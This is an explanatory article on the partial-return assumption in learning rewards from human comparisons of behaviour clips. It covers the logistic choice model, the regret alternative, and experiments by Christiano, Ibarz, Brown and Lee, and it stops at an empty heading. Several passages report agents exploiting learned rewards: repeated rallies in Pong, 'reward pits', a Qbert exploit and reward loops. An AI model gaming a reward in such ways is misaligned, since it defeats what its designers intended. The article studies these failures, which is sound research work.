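# The partial-return assumption in learning rewards from comparisons of behaviour

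## What the assumption says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Somebody has to specify the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a formula over sensor readings, and a simple formula often produces behaviour that scores well without doing the job. The paper's experiments popularised an alternative method, in which a person watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and says which clip in each pair is better, and a reward function is fitted to the answers.

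Fitting requires a rule that connects the unobserved rewards to people's answers. The usual rule, called the partial-return assumption, is that people tend to prefer the clip whose rewards add up to more. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) observe in *SP3O* that most work on learning from preferences still relies on this assumption, but they doubt that it describes people well and propose a variant.

### States, actions and returns

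The vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts over time. Sutton and Barto describe it in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent is in some state, which includes everything about the past that affects the future. The agent takes an action, receives a reward (a single number) and arrives in a new state. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. In a maze, the state is the agent's position and the actions are moves to neighbouring squares. A common reward is −1 for every step before the exit, so a quick escape earns a higher total reward than a slow one.

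Many tasks fall into episodes, such as one game of chess or one run through the maze. An episode ends in a terminal state, after which no more reward can come. The sum of the rewards over a whole episode is its return, and the agent's goal is a policy with the highest possible average return. The goal uses an average because the same action in the same state can have different outcomes.

Some tasks have no natural end, so a plain sum of rewards could grow forever. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if two steps later. With γ = 1 there is no discounting. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), a critical study of the partial-return assumption, mostly uses no discounting.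 The formulas below also use none unless they include γ.

A segment, or clip, is a short stretch of an episode, made up of n actions and the n + 1 states before, between and after them. Its partial return is the sum of the rewards on those n steps only. The person who compares two segments sees what the agent did but not the rewards. Under the theory, a true reward function still underlies the person's choices, and the learner has to recover it, or at least find one that leads to the same best behaviour.

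### From sums to probabilities

Write R(A) for the partial return of segment A and R(B) for that of segment B. The partial-return model gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)]

This is the softmax form, and it is how Christiano and colleagues wrote the model. Each segment has a weight, the exponential of its partial return, and its chance of winning is its share of the total weight. Dividing the top and the bottom of the fraction by exp R(A) gives

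P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))]

The logistic function is logistic(x) = 1 / [1 + exp(−x)], so the right-hand side is simply its value at x = R(A) − R(B):

P(A over B) = logistic(R(A) − R(B))

Suppose A has a partial return of 3 and B a partial return of 1. In the softmax form, the weights are about 20.09 and 2.72, and A's share is 20.09 / 22.80, or 0.88. The logistic form gives the same 0.88 using only the difference of 2, so partial returns of 103 and 101 also give 0.88. Equal partial returns give one half.

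Under this formula, each extra unit of reward in A's favour multiplies the odds of choosing A by about 2.72, whatever the odds were before. Some versions add a "temperature" that controls how random choices are. Knox and colleagues mostly omit it, since multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect.

The formula is older than reinforcement learning. Statisticians know it as the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which gives each competitor a score and uses the scores to predict who beats whom. Psychologists and economists call the general version, for choices among any number of options, the Luce–Shepard choice rule. The Elo rating in chess uses the same formula, and Christiano and colleagues explain their method by analogy to it; a gap of two units of reward corresponds to about 347 Elo points. The partial-return model adds the assumption that a clip's score is the sum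 of the rewards inside it. Most of the criticism is aimed at this score and leaves the choice rule in place.

### Fitting a reward to the answers

The learner begins with a candidate reward function, typically a neural network, that assigns a number to every step. Adding the numbers within each clip gives two candidate partial returns, and the formula turns them into a predicted probability. The learner then adjusts the candidate until the predictions agree with the answers as well as they can. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss,

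loss = − Σ [μ₁ log P(A over B) + μ₂ log P(B over A)]

where the sum runs over all the labelled pairs. The two numbers μ₁ and μ₂ record the answer: 1 and 0 if the person preferred A, 0 and 1 if the person preferred B, one half each if the person found them equally good. Christiano and colleagues leave out pairs that the person could not compare. The reward function with the lowest loss is the one under which the answers actually collected were most probable.

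For the earlier pair with candidate sums of 3 and 1, a choice of A adds −ln 0.88, about 0.13, to the loss, and a choice of B adds 2.13. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap R(A) − R(B) is the predicted probability of A minus μ₁. The slope is −0.12 if the person chose A, so training raises the gap slightly. It is 0.88 if the person chose B, so training lowers the gap much more strongly. An answer of "equally good" gives a slope of 0.38, which moves the gap towards zero.

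A single answer therefore indicates which clip has the higher score, but not by how much. With only one pair and one answer, the learner could always lower the loss by widening the gap between the two scores. The size of the gap has to come from disagreement among answers. If a hundred people judged the same pair and 88 chose A, the loss would be lowest at a gap of almost exactly 2. Assmus and colleagues use this relation directly, though with a different score for the clips. They collect several answers to one comparison and apply the inverse of the logistic function to the proportion favouring one clip, which recovers the gap.

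The learner is not told which step of a clip led to the preference, and only the clips' total rewards enter the loss. It can divide a total among the steps because the same kinds of step recur in many clips, combined with different other steps. A step that appears often in rejected clips ends up with a low reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent on the fitted reward.

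The loss is compatible with any rule for the probabilities, so, as Knox and colleagues point out, it is underspecified until someone defines P. The partial-return assumption enters only in that definition. If people in fact choose on some other basis, the fitting procedure does not detect this and still returns the step rewards whose sums best fit their answers.

### What has to be true of people

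A person whose choices followed the model exactly would judge a clip by adding up the rewards of its steps. Each step's reward would depend on that step alone, and all steps would count equally. Ten uneventful steps worth 0 each would tie with a clip that contains one triumph worth +10, one disaster worth −10 and eight uneventful steps. This is a strong claim about human judgment, and some psychological work is evidence against it. *Preference Transformer* (2023) cites Kahneman on people's sensitivity to remarkable moments and replaces the plain sum with a weighted one. Its weights depend on the entire clip, and a step's reward can depend on earlier steps.

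Under the partial-return assumption, only rewards within a segment count. In chess, the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, so any segment from the middle of a game has a partial return of 0. A segment that stops one move before checkmate therefore ties with an uneventful one, though a person who knows chess would hardly consider them equal.

Without discounting, the order of rewards doesn't matter either. Rewards of 3, 0, 0 and rewards of 0, 0, 3 have the same sum, and Christiano and colleagues remark that leaving out the discount models a person who is indifferent about when things happen in the clip. They say that discounting explicitly, or inferring the person's own discounting, would be just as reasonable. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the late reward would shrink to 2.43 and the first clip would be preferred with probability 0.64. Knox and colleagues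 are sceptical of fixing γ below 1 in advance, because a rater's discounting is unobservable and research in psychology and economics has found that people do not usually discount by a constant factor per step.

Finally, the probability of mistakenly choosing the lower-scoring clip must depend only on the gap between the sums, in the same way for every person and every pair. If two clips differ by 2 in reward, the model gives a 0.88 probability of choosing the higher-scoring one, whether the clips look nearly identical on screen or obviously different. The model also predicts that mistakes vanish as the gap grows, which is implausible for human raters. Christiano and colleagues addressed this by assuming that the person answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.88 to 0.84 and keeps every prediction between 0.05 and 0.95. This change accounts for lapses of attention and slips of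 the hand, but the model still scores each clip by the sum of its rewards.

### State values, action values and regret

Describing what a sum of rewards misses requires some way to measure what lies beyond the clip. Reinforcement learning has two standard quantities for this. The state value V*(s) is the expected future reward from state s if the agent acts optimally from there on. The action value Q*(s, a) is the expected future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The two are connected by

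Q*(s, a) = average of [r + V*(s′)]

where r is the reward on the step, s′ is the next state, and the average runs over everything that chance might do. V*(s) is the largest action value available in s, and a terminal state has a value of 0. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates the idea with a hole of golf at −1 per stroke. The best play from the tee in that example is two drives and a putt, so the tee has a value of −3; any spot on the green is one putt from the hole and has a value of −1.

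Regret measures how much the agent's choices lowered its expected return. On one step it is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), the value of the best action minus the value of the action that the agent took. It is 0 for an optimal action and positive for any other. The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

Suppose an agent in the maze is five moves from the exit and earns −1 per move. The state value is −5. A move towards the exit has an action value of −1 − 4 = −5, and so a regret of 0. A move away from the exit has an action value of −1 − 6 = −7 and so a regret of 2, one for the wasted move and one for the move needed to undo it. Both moves earn the same reward of −1.

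Knox and colleagues propose regret as the score on which people choose, and keep the logistic choice rule:

P(A over B) = logistic(regret(B) − regret(A))

For the two moves in the maze, the partial-return model predicts that people choose each with probability 0.5, while the regret model predicts that they choose the move towards the exit with probability 0.88. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats these as the two mainstream models of preference. The regret model requires more of the person, who has to recognise good and bad decisions on sight. Assmus and colleagues object that the person may not know what optimal behaviour looks like, and would then have little basis for judging regret.

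### Where a partial return comes from

The definitions in Knox and colleagues imply an exact relation between partial return and regret. It needs one more quantity, the effect of chance on a step:

luck on one step = [r + V*(s′)] − Q*(s, a)

The bracket is what the step turned out to be worth, counting both the reward and the value of the new state. Q*(s, a) is the action's average value. If an action can have only one result, the two are equal and luck is 0. Otherwise luck can be positive or negative, but it averages 0 for any given action.

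Now subtract the regret of a step from its luck. The action value appears in both and drops out:

luck − regret = r + V*(s′) − V*(s)

The right-hand side is the step's reward plus the change in state value, an instance of what the literature calls potential-based shaping. Add it up over the whole segment. The rewards sum to the partial return. The state values mostly cancel, because every state in the middle of the segment appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives there, and once with a minus sign, when the agent leaves. What survives is the value of the last state minus the value of the first. Rearranging gives

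partial return = V*(start) − V*(end) − regret + luck

where regret and luck are now totals for the segment. With discounting, the identity still holds if V*(end) carries a factor of γⁿ and the regret and luck of each step carry the same discount as its reward.

As an example of the identity, suppose a one-step segment begins in a state of value 10. The agent takes an action of value 8, receives a reward of 3 and ends in a state of value 4. Regret is 10 − 8 = 2, and luck is 3 + 4 − 8 = −1. The identity gives 10 − 4 − 2 − 1 = 3, which is the reward. Now suppose the agent takes a second step, an optimal action of value 4 that brings a reward of 5 and ends the episode. This step has a regret of 0 and a luck of 5 + 0 − 4 = 1. For the two steps together, the value of the middle state cancels out and the identity gives 10 − 0 − 2 + 0 = 8, which is the sum of the rewards, 3 + 5.

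The endpoint part, V*(start) − V*(end), is how much the agent's best achievable expected return fell between the first state and the last. Regret is the expected reward the agent lost through its choices. Luck is how far chance moved the result above or below the average for those choices.

The value of the end state is subtracted in the partial return, so among segments with the same start, regret and luck, the one that ends in the worst state has the highest partial return. This is because reward already collected no longer lies ahead. In the maze, the move away from the exit lowers the state value from −5 to −6, which contributes +1 to its partial return, and its regret of 2 brings the total to −1. The move towards the exit raises the state value from −5 to −4, which contributes −1, and it has no regret, so its total is also −1. A person who looked only at partial return could not tell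 the good move from the bad one.

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, derived a decomposition of the same form for a different problem, estimating the effects of actions from recorded experience. They treat chance as a second player, "nature", that chooses the next state after the agent has acted. The return then splits into the average return from the starting state, the effect of the agent's actions and the effect of nature's. They give the example of a lottery in which two people choose equally good numbers and one wins a million dollars. They measure actions against any chosen policy, where Knox and colleagues use the optimal one, so their skill term can be positive while regret can only reduce the return. Their luck term covers only chance in the next state, while the luck term in the identity above also includes chance in the reward.

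Subtracting the identity for segment B from the identity for segment A gives the gap in partial return, which is all the partial-return model uses. This gap equals the gap in regret with its sign reversed, plus any differences in endpoint values and luck. Those extra differences disappear if both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the episode and involve no chance, because the start values are then equal and the end values and luck are 0. Knox and colleagues note that the two preference models coincide in this case. For example, someone comparing two complete games with the same opening position and no dice will give the same answers whether they judge by total reward or by quality of play.

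Short clips from the middle of an episode seldom meet those conditions. They usually start in different states and stop before the outcome is settled, so one clip can have the higher sum merely because of where the recording was cut. Where chance plays a part, a clip can also have the higher sum because a poor choice happened to turn out well. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) distinguish partial return, which always measures outcomes, from regret, which measures decisions. Partial return also counts only the outcomes inside the clip. If the effects of luck are not removed from regret, it equals V*(start) minus the sum of the partial return and V*(end). This is how far the reward the agent collected, plus what it could still expect at the end, fell short of what it could expect at the start. This version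 of regret also measures outcomes, but it takes into account the states at both ends of the clip.

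## The 2017 experiments that made summed reward the default

Early systems that learned from comparisons mostly showed the expert whole runs, which avoided the problem of clips that start and stop partway through a task. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) designed the method in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* with swarms of small robots in mind. Nobody could write down a reward for one robot in a swarm, and simulators were too slow and inaccurate to replace real robots. So a robot performed a complete run, an expert ranked it against earlier runs, and a learning algorithm fitted a score to the rankings. The robot then used the score to choose its next attempt.

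The score was effectively a sum. The algorithm sorted the robot's sensor and motor readings into typical situations, at most a thousand or so, and gave each situation a weight. A run's score was its average weight over time, so a run that spent 60% of its time in a situation of weight 2 and 40% in one of weight −1 scored 0.8. For runs of the same length, average weight and total weight give the same ranking, so each weight works as the reward for one step.

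In one test, the robot had to cross a maze in runs of 2,000 steps. The expert judging the runs was a program that favoured whichever run came closer to the target or reached it sooner. The robot reached the far end after showing the expert 39 runs on average, against 140 for a version that used the rankings directly and learned no score. Akrour and colleagues add that an expert may like only a fragment of a run.

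A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) reduced the number of questions the expert had to answer. Its algorithm chose each new run for how useful the expert's answer was likely to be, and the expert compared that run only with the best so far. After about 15 comparisons, the algorithm matched inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with much more information because it infers a reward from an expert's own demonstration. In one test, a simulated cancer treatment, a program took the expert's place. It compared runs only by tumour size and toxicity at the end of twelve months, a criterion that a sum over the whole treatment can only approximate.

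*Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control* (Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami, 2012) also estimated a reward from preferences between dialogues. *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) used something very close to the later formula. It scored each run by the discounted sum of its step rewards and put the difference between two runs' sums through a logistic function. This logistic term had little influence, however. With 20 comparisons, it made up one twentieth of the likelihood of each answer, and the rest depended only on whether the preferred run had the higher sum. The runs all began in the same state, and the simulated expert judged them by total reward. When full runs share a fixed start, judging by total reward agrees with judging by quality of play, apart from luck, so summing did little harm here.

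Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, showed the expert pairs of short runs instead. They considered these easier to assess, and the expert no longer had to know how well a whole policy performs. Most runs lasted 10 or 20 steps. Those in a bicycle-balancing task lasted 300, which was only a few seconds of riding. Both runs in a pair began in the same state, so the method needed a simulator that could start in any state.

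Wilson and colleagues score a run by its distance from a target policy, without using reward. They assume that the expert has this policy in mind and prefers the run that looks more like what the policy would have done from the same start. Their model measures how far the run's states and actions are from the target policy's at each step, then adds up the distances. The expert tends to prefer the run with the smaller total, and mistakes are most common when the totals are close. This is nearer to regret than to partial return because it compares behaviour with a standard of good behaviour, although it would also penalise an equally good but different route. In the experiments, a program that knew the target policy answered the questions. In a task where an underpowered car has to escape from a valley, 50 well-chosen questions did as well as more than 500 random ones.

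### Short clips with a summed score

The 2017 experiments joined these two lines of work by combining summed reward with short clips. Christiano and colleagues say their algorithm follows the basic approach of *APRIL* and their way of questioning people closely follows Wilson and colleagues. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the whole-run studies, with less than ten times the human effort.

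Christiano and colleagues gave up the common starting state, so their clips generally begin in different states. They did not want to rely on resetting a system to an arbitrary state, and in a complex environment the agent could never reach most states picked at random. When short runs share a starting state, the value of that state drops out of the comparison, but in the 2017 set-up the values of both the starting and final states remain. Christiano and colleagues admit that different starting states make people's answers harder to interpret, but say their algorithm copes with this even when the raters know nothing about how it works.

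The system runs three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more of the predicted reward.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person.
3. A training procedure fits the reward predictor to the answers.

The processes run at the same time, so the reward changes while the agent is learning from it. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the beginning, the predictor captured only part of the true reward. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, and repeated the same rally. If comparisons continue during training, a person can see such behaviour and choose the alternative. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used behaviour from an untrained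 agent. The rate of new comparisons then fell gradually, to half its initial level after two million time steps.

Robotics clips lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps depending on the task. Atari clips lasted 1.7 seconds, or 25 time steps. Contractors typically took 3 to 5 seconds to compare a pair.

The reward predictor was an ensemble, usually of three neural networks. Each network learned from a different random sample of the answers, and the system averaged their outputs after putting them on a common scale. To choose which pairs to show people, the system drew ten times as many candidates as it needed and kept those for which the networks' predictions of the winner differed most. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation to asking the most useful question, and in some tasks randomly chosen pairs worked better.

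The assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time also limits the damage from a single mistake. Suppose the predictor scores clip A 10 units above clip B, and the person clicks on B by accident. Under the plain logistic formula, this answer adds about 10 to the loss, enough to distort the fit. With the 10% assumption, it adds at most 3.

Before the agent used the predicted rewards, the system shifted them to an average of zero and scaled them to a fixed spread. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine the zero point, because adding the same amount to every step changes both sums equally. Christiano and colleagues also removed episodes of variable length.

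The footnote defending the undiscounted sum matters less than it may seem. The experiments used discount factors of 0.99 per step in Atari and 0.995 in robotics when training the agent. Using the same factors within the clips would have given the last step 79% of the first step's weight in an Atari clip, and 74% in the longest robotics clip.

### Scripted labels, human labels and the true reward

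Most of the experiments used tasks that already had a reward function. Christiano and colleagues hid it from the agents that learned from comparisons, but used it to measure how well each agent did. They compared three sources of guidance: human answers, mostly from contractors unfamiliar with the algorithm; a scripted teacher, which is a program that labels comparisons using the true reward; and ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

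The scripted teacher, which the paper calls a synthetic oracle, always picked the clip that had earned more, however small the gap, and declared a tie if the sums were equal. It therefore followed the partial-return assumption without noise. This matches the paper's definition of success, in which a reward function "generates" someone's preferences if that person always prefers the clip with the larger sum of rewards under that function. Ties were fairly common in Atari games that seldom give points, because in many pairs neither clip earned any.

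In the eight robotics tasks, simulated bodies had to run, swim, reach for a target or keep a pole upright. With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all of them, though their progress was less steady. Depending on the task, human labels were between half as efficient as scripted ones and equally efficient. With 1,400 scripted labels, the agents did slightly better on average than agents that had the true reward.

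That last result looks odd, because the labels contained strictly less information than the reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning that it gave credit earlier, for steps that lead towards success. In their explanation, the fitting procedure assigns positive reward to any behaviour that high reward typically follows. This can happen even if the teacher only adds up points and uses no foresight. If a robot gathers itself and then leaps forward, both movements appear in the winning clip, and the comparison does not show which of them earned the reward, so the predictor may credit both. An agent that learns from this reward then gets some reward for gathering itself, before it has managed a single leap.

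On one task, which involved a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels clearly beat scripted ones. The contractors were told to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which turned out to be useful guidance. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that hand-written bonus helped less.

In the seven Atari games, the agents learned from 5,500 human labels. Results were more mixed:

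| Game | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with 3,300 labels | on most games, similar to scripted labels or slightly worse |
| Seaquest | came near it in the end, but more slowly | as above |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | never matched it, though the agents improved a great deal | as above |
| Qbert | came near it in the end, but more slowly | never beat the first level |
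| Enduro | difficult to learn | beat ordinary reinforcement learning |

The 5,500 human labels often worked about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels, or roughly 3,300. Christiano and colleagues list several possible reasons: mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and bursts of labelling that covered only a narrow part of the game.

In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of blocks, changing their colours and avoiding enemies. The suggested explanation for the failure is that short clips of this game can be confusing and hard to evaluate. A program can read the points directly from the game, while a person has to judge from less than two seconds of play whether anything good happened. The failure may therefore have little to do with whether people want to judge clips by summed reward, but it does mean that they could not supply the labels that the sum would have produced.

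Enduro is a driving game where the player must overtake other cars. An agent acting at random hardly ever overtakes anyone, so there is little reward for ordinary reinforcement learning to learn from and few differences for the scripted teacher to label. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. An agent trained on their labels did better than the standard algorithm used for comparison and about as well as DQN, another well-known algorithm.

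Each human result comes from a single training run, while the scripted results average five runs in robotics and three in Atari. On two of the robotics tasks, one of the researchers supplied the human labels because time was short. Small differences between the human and scripted results therefore mean little, but the failure on Qbert and the success on Enduro are harder to explain by chance.

The experiments that attracted attention were on tasks with no existing reward function to compare with. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a researcher less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800. Even the 5,500 Atari labels cost only about $36 at the US minimum wage, against $25 for the computing. The method appealed to people because it needed so little human time, whether or not its theory of human judgment was right.

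### What the contractors had to judge

The contractors' instructions, which the paper prints, bear directly on the partial-return assumption. In both the robotics and the Atari versions, contractors had to choose the clip "in which better things happen". The robotics version also includes the line "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." The Atari version illustrates the rule with a clip in which the agent shoots an enemy ship and one in which an enemy shoots the agent.

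These are close to instructions for computing a partial return. Without them, a person might prefer a clip because it ends with the robot well balanced, or with a clear shot at the next target. The rule about witnessed events discourages people from counting the value of the end state. Asking where better things happen also directs their attention to outcomes, whereas asking which agent is playing better would have directed it to decisions.

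The Atari instructions also cover the start of the clip: "Don't worry about how the agent got into the situation it is in". It should not matter whether one agent has more lives left or has reached a more advanced level. This excludes bootstrapped return, which adds the person's estimate of future reward to the partial return, because extra lives at the start usually mean better prospects at the end. The advice fits both of the main models, partial return and regret, since neither gives credit for a lucky starting position. Only the rule about witnessed events clearly favours partial return.

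Some instructions also told contractors how to combine good and bad moments. For Reacher, a robot arm that should stay near a red dot, the instructions said that being close for a while and far away for a while is worse than staying at a medium distance throughout. Summing rewards produces this ranking if the penalty grows faster than the distance. With squared distances, for instance, one step at distance 0 and one at distance 2 give a total penalty of 4, while two steps at distance 1 give a total of 2.

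Other instructions fit the sum less well. The Ant instructions put standing upright first and used speed to the right only to break ties. No fixed reward per step can reproduce this strict priority exactly, because enough extra speed would outweigh a moment in which the robot lies on its back. Posture in a 1.5-second clip also depends heavily on how the robot was standing when the clip began, and being upright matters largely because it lets the robot run afterwards. By putting posture first, the instructions therefore made the judgment depend partly on what the robot could do after the clip ended. Ant is also the task on which human labels clearly outperformed the scripted teacher.

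The contractors on the Atari games had to play each game for five minutes before judging clips from it, since short clips alone often do not show what a game is about. Someone who has played Enduro knows that closing in on a car usually comes before passing it. The guide for that game mentioned only passing cars and not being passed, but the contractors also rewarded closing in on a car, despite the rule about witnessed events.

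If reward is measured by the game's points, this departs from partial return. A clip in which the agent closes in on a car and a clip in which it stays behind may both contain no overtaking, so the scripted teacher would rate them equal. People did not, and there are at least two possible explanations. They may have given credit for the overtaking that was about to happen. Or they may have treated getting closer as good in itself and added that up over the clip, in which case they still followed the partial-return model, but with a different reward from the game's. The Enduro result is consistent with both explanations, and the paper presents it only as an example of helpful shaping.

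Instructions can plausibly make this much difference. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either by outcomes or by the quality of decisions, and that training or interface design can tip them one way. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that training people, or rewording the question, moves their answers towards a chosen preference model. The 2017 instructions had therefore already nudged people towards the sum, so the labels are a poor guide to what people would do without such advice.

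### Good agents and the question of how people judge

The experiments with the scripted teacher show that the method can learn a useful reward when the labels follow partial return. They provide no evidence about how people choose, because the teacher was programmed to follow that assumption. Only the human labels could provide that evidence, and the paper evaluates them by how well the resulting agents performed. It does not check how often people preferred the clip with the higher summed reward or fit a competing model to the same labels.

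On many of the tasks, such a check would have revealed little. The simulated Cheetah, for example, earns reward at every step for running to the right as fast as possible, so a clip of fast running usually has a high partial return and also contains good decisions. People judging by regret would mostly choose the same clip as people judging by the sum, so a Cheetah that learns to run well is compatible with either way of judging.

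A more general difficulty is that the fitting procedure returns a reward whatever people based their answers on. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox and colleagues worked out what happens if people choose by regret. The best-fitting reward for a step is then the negative of its regret, known as the optimal advantage. Since regret is never negative, the total can't exceed 0, and an agent reaches 0 exactly when it chooses a best action at every step. An agent that treats the optimal advantage as its reward therefore learns the same optimal behaviour as one with the true reward.

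In the maze from the previous section, every move earns −1 under the true reward, so the agent has to explore to discover which moves are better. If people judge by regret, the fitted numbers are 0 for the move towards the exit and −2 for the move away, so the agent can tell from a single step which way to go. Someone who assumed partial return might take the agent's fast learning as support for the assumption, even though the people who gave the labels had not followed it. Knox and colleagues offer this fast learning as a reason why the method tends to work so well in practice despite describing people poorly.

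The error would show up if the exit moved. A reward of −1 per step would still send the agent to the new exit by the shortest route, but numbers fitted to the old route would lead it to the old exit. Even in the original maze, the argument holds exactly only if the fit is perfect. Errors in a real fit may put the number for the best action in some states slightly above 0. If a few such steps form a loop, the agent can collect reward by repeating it. Knox and colleagues found that the harm depends on how much reward the best loop offers.

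The 2017 results gave people a practical reason to keep using summed reward. A program can score a clip by adding up the predicted rewards of its steps. To score it by regret, the program also needs the best achievable future reward from each state, which changes whenever the reward predictor changes. In 2022, Knox and colleagues wrote that nearly all recent work on learning from pairs of clips assumed partial return. In 2025, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* still called the partial-return model appealing because it makes learning simpler and much research already builds on it.

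## Later systems that kept the sum

Three of the researchers behind the 2017 experiments used the same formula again in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), but added expert demonstrations. In games where points are rare, an untrained agent seldom does anything worth preferring, so comparisons give it little guidance. The researchers therefore first trained the agent to imitate recordings of an expert player. The agent then learned from comparisons of 25-step clips, much as before. The reward network took only the screen image as input, not the agent's action, and a clip's score was the sum of the network's outputs over the clip. These agents beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and reached superhuman scores in two, Pong and Enduro. Most of the labels came from a script with access to the game's points.

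In some runs, Ibarz and colleagues also produced labels without human judgements. They paired clips of the early agent with random clips of the expert and recorded the expert's clip as the winner, whatever happened in either clip. An expert's clip that scores nothing, because the expert spends those 1.7 seconds crossing an empty room, still beats a clip in which the agent scores some points by chance. The fitting procedure treats the label as a comparison of two sums of reward, although it is closer to a comparison of the quality of play. The extra labels helped in three games that require a lot of exploration and did harm in Breakout, where the expert's recordings were poor.

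The human raters were contractors told, as in 2017, to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. They still preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. A similar habit had helped the 2017 agents in Enduro, but here it produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeats some fruitless behaviour indefinitely. Human labels did better than scripted ones only in Beamrider, and did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

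The partial-return assumption may have contributed to the pits. A person who likes a clip because the agent is heading somewhere promising is giving credit for what comes next, but the formula assigns that credit to steps inside the clip. The agent can then collect it repeatedly without arriving. Ibarz and colleagues did not test this explanation, and there were other problems. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the contractors penalised deaths, which the game's score ignores, and learning was very sensitive to labelling mistakes.

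### Ranked demonstrations

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which applied the same formula to rankings of complete runs. The goal was to train an agent that surpasses the player it learned from. Inverse reinforcement learning usually looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, so the agent inherits the demonstrator's weaknesses. T-REX starts from mediocre runs, ranked from worst to best, and looks for a reward that gives the better runs higher totals. If the fitted reward captures what makes one run better than another, the agent can improve on the best run it was shown.

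In the main Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues used twelve runs per game, which make only 66 pairs. To get more training data, they cut the runs into pieces, typically 50 to 100 observations long, and gave each piece the rank of its run. The network assigned a reward to every observation, and they put the sums over two pieces of equal length into the usual formula. For most games, they used 6,000 such pairs.

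A piece's inherited rank can contradict its own rewards. Suppose one run scored 30 points and another 10, but the piece from the better run contains no points and the piece from the worse run contains three. With one unit of reward per point, the partial-return model would give the better run's piece only a 0.05 probability of winning, but T-REX labels it the winner. Brown and colleagues accept such labels as noise. Over thousands of pairs, the fitted reward becomes higher for whatever is more common in good runs, whether or not it earns points at that moment.

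They also found that the method worked better when the piece from the better run never began earlier than the piece from the worse one. They think this encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses. Such a reward measures how far the agent has got, which can be useful for training but differs from the points earned on a step.

T-REX outperformed the best demonstration in seven of eight games. In Breakout it averaged 221 points, against 32 for the best demonstration, but in Hero it scored nothing. A high score is weak evidence that the fitted reward is right. In Qbert, T-REX reached about 32,000 points, against 800 for the best demonstration, even though the fitted reward tracked the true one poorly. The agent had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the pyramid, which none of the demonstrations contained.

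The rankings in these tests came from the true scores. In another test, Brown and colleagues showed online workers pairs of videos of the runs and asked which performance was better. The workers' rankings agreed with the true ones for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and the agent still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

### Relabelling stored experience

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) kept the formula but changed how the agent learns, to reduce the number of questions. In the 2017 system, the reward kept changing during training, so the agent learned only from recent experience. PEBBLE stores the agent's past steps and recalculates their rewards whenever the fitted reward changes, so the agent can also learn from old experience.

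In the summed form, the network assigns a number to each step separately, so updating a stored step's number takes only one evaluation of the network.

PEBBLE also lets the agent explore before anyone answers a question. During this phase, the agent earns reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. The first clips then show varied behaviour, which is easier to judge than random twitching.

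With 1,400 answers from a scripted teacher, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward in three locomotion tasks. A version of the 2017 method did not match its own true-reward counterpart even with 2,100 answers. Lee and colleagues also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip by judging 50 comparisons themselves. Christiano and colleagues had needed 900 for a similar feat.

Many later methods kept the formula along with other parts of PEBBLE. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) builds on PEBBLE to handle raters who disagree. It describes the summed score as "similar to most prior work" and cites six papers, including those of Ibarz and colleagues and Lee and colleagues. Its hundred simulated raters differ in how often they make mistakes and how short-sighted they are, but they all judge a clip by adding up its true rewards,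 sometimes with unequal weights.

### One score for a whole answer

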